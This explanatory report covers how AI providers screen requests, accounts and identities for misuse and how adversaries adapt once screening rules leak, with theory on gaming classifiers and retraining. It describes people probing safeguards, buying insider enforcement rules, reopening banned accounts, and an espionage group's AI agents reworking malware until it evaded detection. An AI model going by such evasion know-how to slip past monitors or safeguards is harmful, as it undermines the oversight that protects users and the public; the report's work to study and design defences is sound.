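# Screening for AI misuse when bad actors learn how it works

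## What misuse screening checks and how its rules become known

AI companies and cloud providers screen for misuse to keep people from using their systems for harm, such as computer break-ins, fraud or work on weapons. A provider can check a single request, an account's behaviour over time, or the customer's identity. Each check applies a screening rule, which consists of the signals the provider examines, the threshold at which it acts and the action it takes. People stopped by a rule have a strong reason to find out how it works and change the signals they give off.

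Anyone who designs such a rule therefore needs to know how quickly bad actors adapt once they learn it, and which designs still stop them afterwards. Adaptation time is the time between a change in screening and the recovery of the activity that the change had stopped. If a provider sees no recovery, the misuse has not necessarily ended, because the same people may have moved to a competitor with weaker screening, which is known as displacement.

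### Requests, accounts and identities

A request classifier is a model that judges one prompt or one answer and allows or blocks it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs several of them on every request to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. If a user asks Fable 5 about toxicology, for example, the signal is the content of the conversation, which includes files and search results that the user never typed, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The threshold is a boundary between ordinary biology and biology with possible harmful uses, which Anthropic describes in words and not as a number. If the conversation crosses it, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead, and the user sees a notice of the switch.

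OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two-stage screening. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model examines those and blocks the high-risk answers. Both stages can miss a harmful project made up of individually permissible steps spread over several sessions, accounts and products, a weakness OpenAI acknowledges in its threat model.

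Account-level monitoring addresses that weakness by judging an account, or a group of linked accounts, by its behaviour over time. OpenAI's signals include repeated attempts to chain software exploits or to get practical help with dangerous biology. An account that reaches a defined risk threshold gets deeper automated review and sometimes human review. OpenAI can monitor the account more closely, switch it to a stricter model, remove its access to sensitive capabilities or, in the most severe response, ban it. OpenAI does not publish figures for the thresholds, but says they vary by product and will change.

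An account signal that is easy to count can be a poor guide to risk. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm and the observed or potential impact. They added the parts instead of multiplying them so that missing evidence for one part would not reduce the whole score to zero, so someone who has built working malware with no known victim still scores high. The number of different attack techniques an account used correlated with the score at only 0.27. They scored the accounts after the bans, so the scores did not determine who was banned, but Anthropic then expanded its detection to cover the behaviour associated with high scores.

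The third point of screening is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies who a customer is, and sometimes what they intend, before or during service. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. It also asks organisations for a legal name, address and registration number. The trigger is vague, as a prompt may appear when a user reaches "certain capabilities" or during routine integrity checks. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a more definite scheme for companies that rent out computing power. Providers would check proof of incorporation, directors, beneficial owners and the stated purpose. The threshold would be a total number of computing operations, initially about what it took to train models such as GPT-4. Above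 it, providers would keep records, report high-risk customers to the government and refuse any customers that export rules exclude.

### How rules become known

A screening rule leaks whenever bad actors learn it, by whatever means, and many leaks involve no theft. Providers publish a good deal about their rules themselves. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that users who circumvent safeguards can lose access. Anthropic lists grounds for account bans on a help page, including repeated policy violations and account creation from an unsupported location, and its Fable 5 page names the categories that the classifiers look for. Anthropic also publishes threat reports with worked cases, partly so that other developers can recognise the same patterns, but bad actors can read them too. Providers tend to keep the thresholds private. OpenAI's system card summarises an internal report from which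 the company withheld details that could help attackers.

A provider's own documents can reveal a rule it meant to hide. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that silently downgraded some requests about building advanced AI models. A 319-page safety document disclosed the safeguard, and users found it there within days, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Anthropic apologised and made the downgrades visible. In an explanation reprinted by Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, which takes time to achieve, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer honest people.

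Users who probe this way infer the rules from outcomes. Each visible block reveals something about where the boundary lies, and with enough blocks a user can work it out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that persistent actors "continuously test our safeguards". As one countermeasure, Anthropic bills for certain requests that it refuses before producing any output, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". It does so only in the categories where honest users least often trigger the classifiers. A ban reveals less than a block because it arrives late and any of many earlier requests could have led to it.

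Insiders can sell screening rules that outsiders would otherwise have to infer. The clearest documented case comes from online retail. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020), consultants to merchants paid over $100,000 in bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors. In return, they allegedly got suspended accounts reinstated and obtained confidential procedures that gave them insight into Amazon's enforcement. Prosecutors put the competitive benefit at more than $100 million. The IRS, the US tax agency, later announced a prison sentence for the first of the six defendants. If those figures are right, the bribes were small compared with the gain, and no AI company should assume its own reviewers would refuse similar offers.

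Companies can also disclose internal information by accident. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that around 500,000 lines of code were exposed. A security researcher told Nolan that the code could help people try to work around safeguards, though the article does not indicate that screening rules themselves were exposed. Other disclosure is required by law. Anthropic published its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) because European law requires reporting on content moderation and enforcement.

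### Knowing a rule and acting on it

A leak does harm only if the people who learn the rule can change a signal it uses and are willing to accept the effort or expense of doing so. That effort or expense is the manipulation cost, and theorists build their formal models of gaming around it.

Banking shows how little effort evasion can take. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and customers responded by breaking up their transactions to stay below that figure. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reporting, and more customers began to evade it. The rule had been public for years, but customers had little reason to evade it until regulators enforced it.

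Other signals are hard to change even when people know about them. Knowing that Anthropic asks for a physical passport or identity card does not give someone one. OpenAI's own attack tests also suggest that knowing a safeguard policy is far from enough to defeat it. Its internal testers could see the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot, yet one measured portion of their automated search still used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computation of the model under attack. That figure measures the size of a search, not the computation needed for one success, so it gives no direct estimate of what a determined outsider would need. The testers did find new ways through, which OpenAI then worked to close.

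AI is reducing some of the effort needed to adapt to a defence. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Those products belonged to other companies and were not screening access to Claude, but a defence that relies on adaptation being laborious is now weaker than it was.

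### Why thresholds cannot simply be tightened

Tightening a threshold so that weaker evidence is enough to flag an account can catch bad actors who slip under it, but when misusers are rare, most flagged accounts can belong to honest users. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 accounts belong to misusers, and a detector catches 90% of misusers with a false positive rate (the share of honest users it wrongly flags) of 0.1%. It flags 90 misusers and about 1,000 of the 999,900 honest accounts, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts belong to misusers.

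In general, with a share *b* of misusers, a catch rate *c* and a false positive rate *f*, the guilty share of flagged accounts (the detector's precision) is

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When misuse is rare, honest users make up most of that fraction's denominator. The other rows below use invented rates to show what happens when the provider moves the threshold or misusers adapt.

| Setting | Misusers caught | Honest accounts flagged | Guilty share of flags |
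|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: catches 90%, flags 0.1% of honest users | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Tightened: catches 99%, flags 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Loosened: catches 50%, flags 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Starting point after half of those caught learn to avoid it | 45 | 1,000 | 4.3% |

Tightening the screening here catches nine more misusers, but also about 9,000 more honest people. When misusers adapt, the provider catches fewer of them, while the burden on everyone else stays the same.

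Published work shows the same problem. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) has a worked example with ten times as much misuse and ten times the false positive rate, and it also arrives at 8.3%. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector scored 0.879 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, but it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases. At that rate, only one detector in the comparison had more than half of its alerts correct. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, warns that precision measured on a test set that is half harmful is a poor guide to how many flags will be wrong in actual use.

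Checking in stages helps because 8% of those 1,090 accounts belong to misusers, compared with 0.01% of accounts at the first check. But a second check helps less than multiplying the two checks' error rates would suggest, because the honest users who remain were flagged for resembling misusers. The detector with the 0.879 score wrongly flagged 39% of deliberately difficult harmless cases but only 12% of ordinary ones.

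In biology, stricter screening has also blocked more harmless requests. SecureBio, an outside tester, found that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. Anthropic went further and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier later cut those blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The company achieved this by teaching the classifier finer distinctions, which took weeks, and dual-use research stayed blocked.

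### How this differs from lending and admissions

Strategic classification is the theory of classifiers whose subjects spend money or effort changing their features to get the result they want. Its usual examples are bank loans and university admissions, where applicants learn what the bank or university rewards and adjust. Misuse screening differs from these examples in ways that affect how far the theory's results apply.

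Unlike loan applicants, who must show that they qualify, AI users are approved by default, and most honest users never think about the screening rule or prepare for it. They have no reason to adjust when the rule tightens, so the stricter rule harms them through unexplained refusals and bans.

Bad actors can also return after a ban, and may need only another account to do so, whereas a borrower who defaults carries a credit record. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user after automated detection and human review. It later wrote to a Canadian minister that it had found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its separate threshold for telling the police. The user later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Ground News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the company discovered the second account only after police had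 named the killer. Keeping a banned person out therefore depends on account linkage, the ability to tell that several accounts belong to one actor.

An AI provider often can't find out whether a user it screened was really misusing its system, because any harm happens elsewhere. A bank, by comparison, eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid. OpenAI banned a user who had described a tool for monitoring social media, but it could not verify whether any Chinese government entity had used the tool. It is also often unclear whether a ban was correct. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026. About one in ten appeals succeeded, but most banned users never appealed, which could be because they were guilty, didn't care or had opened a new account. An earlier edition lists 1.45 million banned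 accounts for the previous six months, but the increase doesn't measure a change in misuse because the bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Outsiders cannot simply test the screening systems. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) covers several commercial detectors but reports no access to the main AI companies' in-house monitoring and no known public evaluation of it. Company figures often lack context as well. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for the number of referrals. Even the provider may see little when a business customer holds the monitoring data.

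The evidence on adaptation is mostly indirect. Mathematical models give exact conditions under which a known rule still works, provided their assumptions about costs hold. Controlled experiments can measure how quickly people respond to a disclosed rule, but the participants may have less at stake than criminals do. Company reports on banned accounts cover real misusers, but only those who were caught, and Anthropic says the cases it publishes are not typical. Prices for fake accounts show how much it costs to return after a ban. Audits measure how often identity checks fail, and legal duties to explain decisions determine how much a blocked user is entitled to learn.

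## Theory: classifiers facing people who know the rule

Researchers who study gaming mathematically usually start from a hard case for the provider, in which everyone knows the screening rule exactly and responds in the way that benefits them most. They then work out how many bad actors the rule still stops and how much it burdens honest people. Both answers depend heavily on how difficult or expensive it is to game the rule.

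### From spam filters to a general model

The first models dealt with email spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and an adversary, each with its own gains and losses. The adversary looks for the changes that will get a spam email past the filter with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain from delivery. In one test, the adversary gained 20 points for each spam email delivered and lost 1 point for each one-word change. The test used 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam emails before the simulated spammers adapted, and all 481 afterwards.

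Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounted for this. For every email that looked legitimate, the new filter calculated which spam emails the adversary would have turned into that email, and counted their probabilities toward blocking it. It missed only 93 spam emails and blocked no legitimate ones. But this result depends on the simulated spam still being designed to evade the ordinary filter. An AI provider can't count on bad actors continuing to target its old rule, because the improved rule can leak just as the old one did.

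Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, used a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, in which the adversary moves last. The email provider commits to a filter, and the senders see it and choose the response that suits them best. The provider anticipates this and picks the filter that will perform best after the senders have responded. Brückner and Scheffer argued that this order fits an adversary who can probe the filter, whereas a model in which both sides move at once assumes that the adversary knows nothing about it. Their adversary also has its own aims. A spammer wants emails delivered and does not gain from every mistake the filter makes, so planning for the most damaging possible opponent would be too pessimistic.

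In one experiment, researchers trained several filters on old emails and tested them on later ones from four collections, some of which covered several years. The best leader-follower filter significantly outperformed a standard classifier in 69 comparisons and lost in 6. Against a filter from the simultaneous version of the game, it won only 16 comparisons and lost 14. The emails came from real spammers, so the evidence is stronger than a simulation would provide. But those spammers were reacting to the filters in use at the time and never saw the ones being tested.

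Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turned the leader-follower game into a general theory. They wanted rules that work under public scrutiny because they did not trust secrecy to last. In their model a person starts with features *x* and can change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). The rule *f* gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The best response is the *y* that maximises

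*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2. A rejected person therefore switches to the lowest-cost acceptable set of features if it costs less than 2, and otherwise changes nothing. People the rule already accepts also change nothing.

The strategic error is the share of people whom the rule classifies wrongly once everyone has responded:

Pr[*f*(Δ(*x*)) ≠ *h*(*x*)],

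where Δ(*x*) is the best response and *h*(*x*) is the correct decision for the person's original features. The original features count because a misuser with a well-disguised account is still a misuser.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider gives every account a risk score and blocks scores above 5.5. Honest users' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 6 and misusers' from 5 to 10. Before the rule leaks, 10% of misusers pass and the provider blocks 8% of honest users.

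Then misusers learn the rule. Getting through is worth 2 units of effort to them, as in the model of Hardt and colleagues, and lowering their score by one point takes 1 unit, so they are willing to lower it by up to 2 points. Half of misusers started at 7.5 or below, and all of these now pass. To get back to letting only 10% of misusers through, the provider has to lower its threshold to 3.5, which only those who started at 5.5 or below can reach. That blocks 42% of honest users, assuming they do not adapt.

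Now suppose the score depends on a signal that is four times as hard to change. Misusers can then lower their scores by only half a point, so a threshold of 5.0 is enough, and the provider blocks 17% of honest users.

| Situation | Threshold | Misusers who pass | Honest users blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers do not know the rule | 5.5 | 10% | 8% |
| Misusers know the rule | 5.5 | 50% | 8% |
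| Provider tightens the threshold | 3.5 | 10% | 42% |
| Signal costs four times as much to change | 5.0 | 10% | 17% |

A signal that is hard to fake thus lets the provider stop the same share of misusers while blocking far fewer honest people. How much it helps depends on how quickly the effort of faking grows with the size of the change. If effort rises with the square of the change, making the signal take four times as much effort to fake only halves the change that misusers can manage. The provider then needs a threshold of 4.5 and blocks 25% of honest users.

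The example also shows a problem with using the strategic error to choose a threshold. Once misusers know the rule, tightening it by one point stops another 20% of them and blocks another 17% of honest users. With 100 misusers among 1,000,000 accounts, that means stopping 20 more misusers and blocking about 167,000 more honest users, or about 8,300 for each extra misuser stopped. A provider that minimised the strategic error would set the threshold at 6, block no honest users and let 60% of misusers through.

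Dalvi and colleagues avoided this by treating one kind of mistake as worse than the other. In their tests, blocking a legitimate email was 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as letting a spam email through. For help with biological weapons, an AI provider might reasonably treat missing a misuser as the worse mistake, because one misuser could do enormous harm, but that weighting would be hard to justify for help with spam.

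### Which signals to rely on

Hardt and colleagues proved a general result about costly signals. It applies when the manipulation cost is separable, meaning that it has the form

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}.

In the simplest case, every set of features has a difficulty score. Moving to a set with a higher score takes effort equal to the difference, and moving to one with a lower score takes none.

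A rejected person who decides to change will aim for the accepted features that take the least effort to acquire. That minimum effort determines who gets in, and the rest of the rule makes no difference, so the provider loses nothing by replacing a complicated rule with one that accepts everyone whose features take at least that much effort. The best rule is therefore a single threshold on effort. The provider can find a nearly optimal threshold by trying different ones on labelled examples and counting the errors that would remain after everyone responded.

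The researchers tested the method on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. Some of the 15 signals were easy for a spammer to change, such as the length of the text. Others were hard to change without defeating the spammer's purpose, such as the link in a review meant to spread it. The researchers' classifier beat a standard one when simulated spammers gamed the signals even slightly, and it still did when they deliberately gave it the wrong values for how hard each signal was to change. However, they described the values they chose as "rather arbitrary", so we can't learn much from the test about how hard real spammers would find these changes.

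The link example suggests where AI screening might find signals that are hard to fake. A misuser can easily change how a request looks, but an answer without the harmful content is useless to that person. Examining answers as well as requests therefore probably gives a provider a signal that is harder to fake than requests alone.

Many cheap signals are still informative, though, and a provider that ignored them would lose useful evidence. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out how much weight such signals should get. In their model, the signal that a decision-maker sees is

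*x* = *η* + *mβγ*.

Here *η* is the person's natural level, which the decision-maker wants to know, and *γ* is that person's ability to game. *β* is the weight the rule puts on the signal, and *m* is how easily people in general can manipulate the signal. More weight leads to more gaming. If everyone gamed by the same amount, the decision-maker could subtract that amount, so the damage comes from differences in how much people game.

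Take the case where *m* is 1 and where natural levels and gaming ability vary equally and independently. A naive decision-maker looks at data from before the rule existed and sets the weight at 1. If the decision-maker keeps re-estimating the weight as people respond, it eventually settles at about 0.68. The best weight is lower still, at about 0.59. In this case Frankel and Kartik's formula for the average squared error reduces to (1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴, which gives these results:

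| Weight on the signal | How the decision-maker chose it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the signal | 1.00 |
| 1 | Assumes that nobody games | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Re-estimates until the weight settles | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Allows for how the weight affects gaming | 0.29 |

The naive rule does no better than ignoring the signal. Most of the improvement comes from taking gaming into account at all, and the last reduction in weight adds a little more. A weight of 0.68 already makes the best use of the data the rule receives, so lowering it slightly does almost no direct harm, while people game less and the data improve.

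Keeping the weight that low takes discipline, because once the decision-maker sets it at 0.59, a weight of 0.74 would be more accurate on the incoming data. An analyst who raised the weight to match would bring the gaming back. Frankel and Kartik also noted that a firm needs enough market power for its own rule to affect how people behave. A single small bank can't make borrowers stop gaming their credit scores. AI providers are probably in a better position, since misusers who adapt to a particular provider's screening are responding to that provider's rule.

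Unlike in the simple case, misusers have much more reason to game than honest users. Frankel and Kartik allowed for this kind of link between gaming and being a bad actor, such as when unscrupulous sellers buy fake reviews and also sell worse products. The best weight is still below any positive weight at which re-estimation settles. But it can be above the naive weight if the link is strong and gaming is mild, because gaming then narrows the gap between good and bad actors, so each remaining difference means more.

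Their advice can reverse when the decision-maker values gaming ability itself, as a college might value a student's ability to prepare for a test. When *m* equals 1, this happens once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the decision-maker wants to reward. An AI provider has no reason to reward skill at evasion, so the exception should not apply. Frankel and Kartik also suggested reducing the weight most on the signals that are easiest to fake. A credit score, for instance, should rely relatively more on the length of credit history than on current borrowing if the history is harder to manipulate.

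### What honest people pay

Strategic classification normally assumes that honest people adapt too, so its results favor strict rules more than they should for AI screening. In the worked example, if honest users could also lower their scores by 2 points, a threshold of 3.5 would block only 8% of them, the same as before the leak. The provider would recover all of its accuracy, but honest users would have to put in effort to lower their scores.

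*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures that effort. Its "social burden" is the minimum effort that people who deserve acceptance would need to get it, averaged across all of them, whether or not they make that effort. In the worked example, it rises from 0.02 at a threshold of 5.5 to 0.52 at 3.5. With the signal that takes more effort and a threshold of 5.0, it is 0.33. Such signals therefore help honest people as a group, but those who still land on the wrong side of the threshold need four times as much effort for each point. For example, a passport is a good signal partly because it is hard to fake, but an honest person without one may find it just as hard to pass the screening.

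Milli and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable in a broad class of models where looking better always takes effort and looking worse takes none. Any threshold that is more accurate under gaming than the ordinary one also imposes a higher social burden. The leader-follower optimum has the highest accuracy and the heaviest burden of all the thresholds worth considering. They therefore recommended a threshold between the ordinary one and this optimum in many settings. They also suggested tightening the threshold gradually, since people need time to learn how a new rule works. That is sensible if the provider can tell how fast people are learning, which the model does not predict.

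The burden can also be uneven. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a stricter threshold would widen the gap in what creditworthy people from the two groups have to do to qualify. The difference in scores was measured, but the size of the gap in burden is hypothetical because the researchers assumed how hard it is to raise a score. In AI screening, the more burdened group may be biologists and security researchers, whose legitimate work looks more like misuse than most people's.

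In Brückner and Scheffer's model of email, honest senders barely changed their emails. When changes were easiest to make, senders added about 15 words to each spam email and between one and two to each legitimate one. Most honest AI users have just as little reason to adapt, so the worked example's 42% is the more relevant figure for them.

### How well the assumptions fit misuse

Hardt and colleagues assumed that the provider knows how hard it is for people to change their features. AI providers can only estimate this, and a modest error can have a large effect. If misusers in the worked example can lower their scores by 3 points instead of the assumed 2, the strict threshold of 3.5 lets through 30% of them and still blocks 42% of honest users.

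The assumption that costs are separable is also doubtful. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticises it because it makes moving between any two sets of features free in at least one direction. Switching between two equally harmless-looking patterns of use may well take an account effort both ways. The paper allows a wider range of costs and lets people differ in which outcome they prefer.

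Allowing a wider range of costs makes the best rule harder to find. Hardt and colleagues proved that with general costs even getting close to the optimum is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP. This holds even if the provider knows who is honest. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats that the global optimum is intractable and defines a local optimum. These results concern the worst case, so a provider may still find a good rule in practice, but it will have no general guarantee that a much better one doesn't exist.

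Another strong assumption is that people respond optimally to the rule. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to suppose that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and Milli and colleagues also doubted that people respond optimally. A provider that plans for perfect responses may block honest users to stop gaming that never happens. But even partial adaptation can still force a provider to block many honest users. If only half of the misusers in the worked example learn the rule, the provider still needs a threshold of 4.0 to hold the pass rate at 10%, and that blocks 33% of honest users. The assumption of near-perfect responses will also become more realistic as AI agents take over testing and adjusting.

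Providers may know more about what misusers want than about what they have the means to do. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, studied how a defender can use such partial knowledge. Standard adversarial training prepares a classifier for a worst-case opponent, who benefits from any mistake. In their tests, a classifier trained this way got 79.8% of unaltered images right, while one with ordinary training got 93.1%. The adversarially trained classifier's accuracy was 45.5% against the worst-case opponent and averaged 69.9% against opponents who wanted one particular wrong answer for each type of image.

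The defender was giving up 13 percentage points of ordinary accuracy partly to prevent mistakes that many opponents would not want to cause. Ehrenberg and colleagues proposed training against a set of plausible aims instead. A smaller set preserves more accuracy but may protect poorly against an opponent whose real aim lies outside it, a risk they judged often manageable. The percentages come from image recognition and do not carry over to AI accounts. The approach does seem suited to misuse screening, though, because a fraudster wants usable help with fraud and gains nothing when a classifier blocks a harmless biology question.

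The models also simplify how bad actors relate to one another. Hardt and colleagues treated each person's response separately, while Brückner and Scheffer merged all senders, honest and abusive, into a single player. Real misusers fall in between, because they can share what they learn. Milli and colleagues cited self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to exchange advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. If sharing halved the manipulation cost in the worked example, misusers could lower their scores by 4 points and 90% would pass at the original threshold. Restoring the 10% rate would mean blocking 75% of honest users. A provider should therefore estimate the manipulation cost for someone who has access to other people's discoveries. Sharing may also help providers link accounts, since accounts that copy the same approach can come to resemble one another.

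The basic model fits misuse worst in assuming that each person has one fixed identity, with one set of features and one decision. A banned misuser may return with another account. If each new account in the worked example gets an independent score and has a 10% chance of passing, someone who opens ten accounts has a 65% chance of getting at least one through, without knowing the rule or changing any signal. The provider then has to consider how hard it is to get a new identity as well as how hard it is to fake a signal, because misusers will choose whichever is easier.

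## Theory: retraining a classifier while bad actors adapt

In the static game, the provider chooses its rule once. In practice, a provider that sees misuse rise again will usually collect new examples and retrain its classifier, and misusers then respond to the new version. Performative prediction is the theory of models whose deployment changes the data they are later judged on. It gives conditions under which this cycle settles on a stable classifier, though not necessarily a good one.

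### Stable and optimal classifiers

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, described people's response with a function *D*. If a provider deploys a model with parameters *θ*, then *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of cases it will receive afterwards. The loss *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) measures how badly the model does on a case *z*. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the cases that its own deployment brings about:

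*PR*(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that this model brought about. Retraining a stable model *θ*ₛ on its own data therefore gives the same model back:

*θ*ₛ minimises E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₛ).

The best rule in the leader-follower game is a performative optimum. In Frankel and Kartik's example, the weight of 0.68 is stable and the weight of 0.59 is optimal.

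A provider can check whether its model is stable by training a new one on current data and seeing whether it does better. This test can't show whether the model is optimal, because current data don't show how misusers would respond to a model that nobody has deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. A screening team may find no reason in its data to change its classifier even though a much better one exists.

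Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also point out that a model can reach a low performative risk either by fitting the current data well, which they call learning, or by pushing people towards behaviour that is easier to predict, which they call steering. For a screening team, steering includes displacement, which lowers the provider's measured risk without necessarily reducing harm.

### When retraining settles

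Perdomo and colleagues studied a provider that repeatedly replaces its model with the one that fits the latest data best. They proved that this process converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

The sensitivity *ε* is the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The strong convexity *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values, so a high *γ* means the data firmly determine the best model. The smoothness *β* limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. Retraining settles if misusers respond weakly enough compared with how firmly the data determine the model.

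Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If that factor is 0.5, the distance at least halves every round. If it is 0.9, the distance is guaranteed to halve within about seven rounds, and if it is 0.99, within about 69.

Perdomo and colleagues also limited how far apart a stable model and an optimal one can be:

distance between their parameters ≤ 2*Lε*/*γ*.

Here *L* is the most that the loss can change when a case changes by one unit. The two models are therefore close if people respond weakly, the loss is not very sensitive to individual cases, or the data determine the model firmly. The bound is an upper limit on the distance between the models' parameters, so the actual gap may be much smaller.

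### A numerical case

Suppose a classifier has one parameter, the provider's estimate of the average level of some signal among misusers. The signal can be negative. Misusers move away from the level the provider is looking for, so their new average is 10 plus *e* times the current estimate. The provider then retrains, and the new average becomes its next estimate. If the loss is half the squared error, *β* and *γ* are both 1, so the condition is met whenever *e* is between −1 and 1.

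| Retraining round | Estimate if *e* = −0.5 | Estimate if *e* = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | −2 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 6.25 | −4.9 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 15.9 |
| Stable value | 6.67 | 4.55 |

At *e* = −0.5, the screening team overshoots at first, but each correction is half the size of the last. After five rounds, the estimate is within about 0.1 of the stable value, and the team can retrain less often unless something else changes.

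At *e* = −1.2, each correction is 20% larger than the one before. Every new model fits the data it was trained on but fails soon after deployment. If misusers respond fully each time, retraining more often only makes the same failures happen sooner. A stable value exists at 4.55, and a team that happened to deploy it would see no reason to change it, but ordinary retraining from any other starting point moves away from it.

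Smaller steps solve the problem here. If the team moves only halfway from its old estimate to the retrained one, the sequence is 10, 4, 4.6, 4.54, and it settles. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) studies a general version of this remedy, in which the provider adds a penalty for changing the model too much at once. But smaller steps only help against overshooting. If *e* were 1.2, misusers would move in the same direction as the estimate, and the estimate would keep moving further in that direction even with half-steps.

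### Where the guarantees stop

In this example misusers change only their average behaviour, and the stable value is also the optimal one. Kabra and Patel proved that the two values differ once the spread of behaviour changes too. If the spread grows by *σ* for each unit of the estimate, the stable model's risk exceeds the optimal model's by a fraction *σ*²/(1 − *e*)². With *e* = −0.5 and *σ* = 0.5, the excess is 11%. Raising *σ* to 1.5 makes the stable model's risk double the optimal model's, and this excess can never be detected by retraining.

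They also showed that the estimate never settles completely if a team retrains on a fixed number of examples each round, because random variation in one round's examples affects how people respond in the next. Suppose the team finds 100 misusers per round and the misusers' signal has a standard deviation of 10. The estimate then varies around the stable value with a standard deviation of about 1.2 if *e* is −0.5, and about 2.3 if *e* is −0.9. Confirmed misusers are rare, so this noise could be a serious problem for AI providers. Collecting more examples each round reduces the noise, as does penalising changes more heavily over time.

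Blocking can violate the convergence condition, which assumes that a small change in the model produces a small change in behaviour. A small change in a threshold can block a request that was previously allowed and make a misuser switch tactics altogether. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the model's value is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists. A provider that trains only on last month's misuse could enter a similar cycle, with misusers returning to an old tactic each time the classifier stops covering it.

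Farina and Perdomo (2026) found a way around this in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. The provider retrains on all the data it has ever collected, rather than only the latest batch, and then picks at random among the models this produces. Farina and Perdomo proved that if the loss is strongly convex, this mixture becomes stable on average however people respond. The mixture also approaches the optimum in the alternating example, but in general they proved only stability. A provider would also have to accept sometimes deploying one of its older models.

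Modern classifiers are often neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their parameters, so the original theorem does not cover them. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) extends the convergence result by assuming that people respond to a model's predictions and not to its parameters. This assumption suits misuse, since misusers see what gets blocked but not the parameters. In the paper's main example, a rejected user tries again with some features changed, much like someone rewording a post that a social network has removed. The extension also needs a stricter assumption about the response, that people only change how often they use existing kinds of behaviour. Misusers break this assumption because they also invent new kinds.

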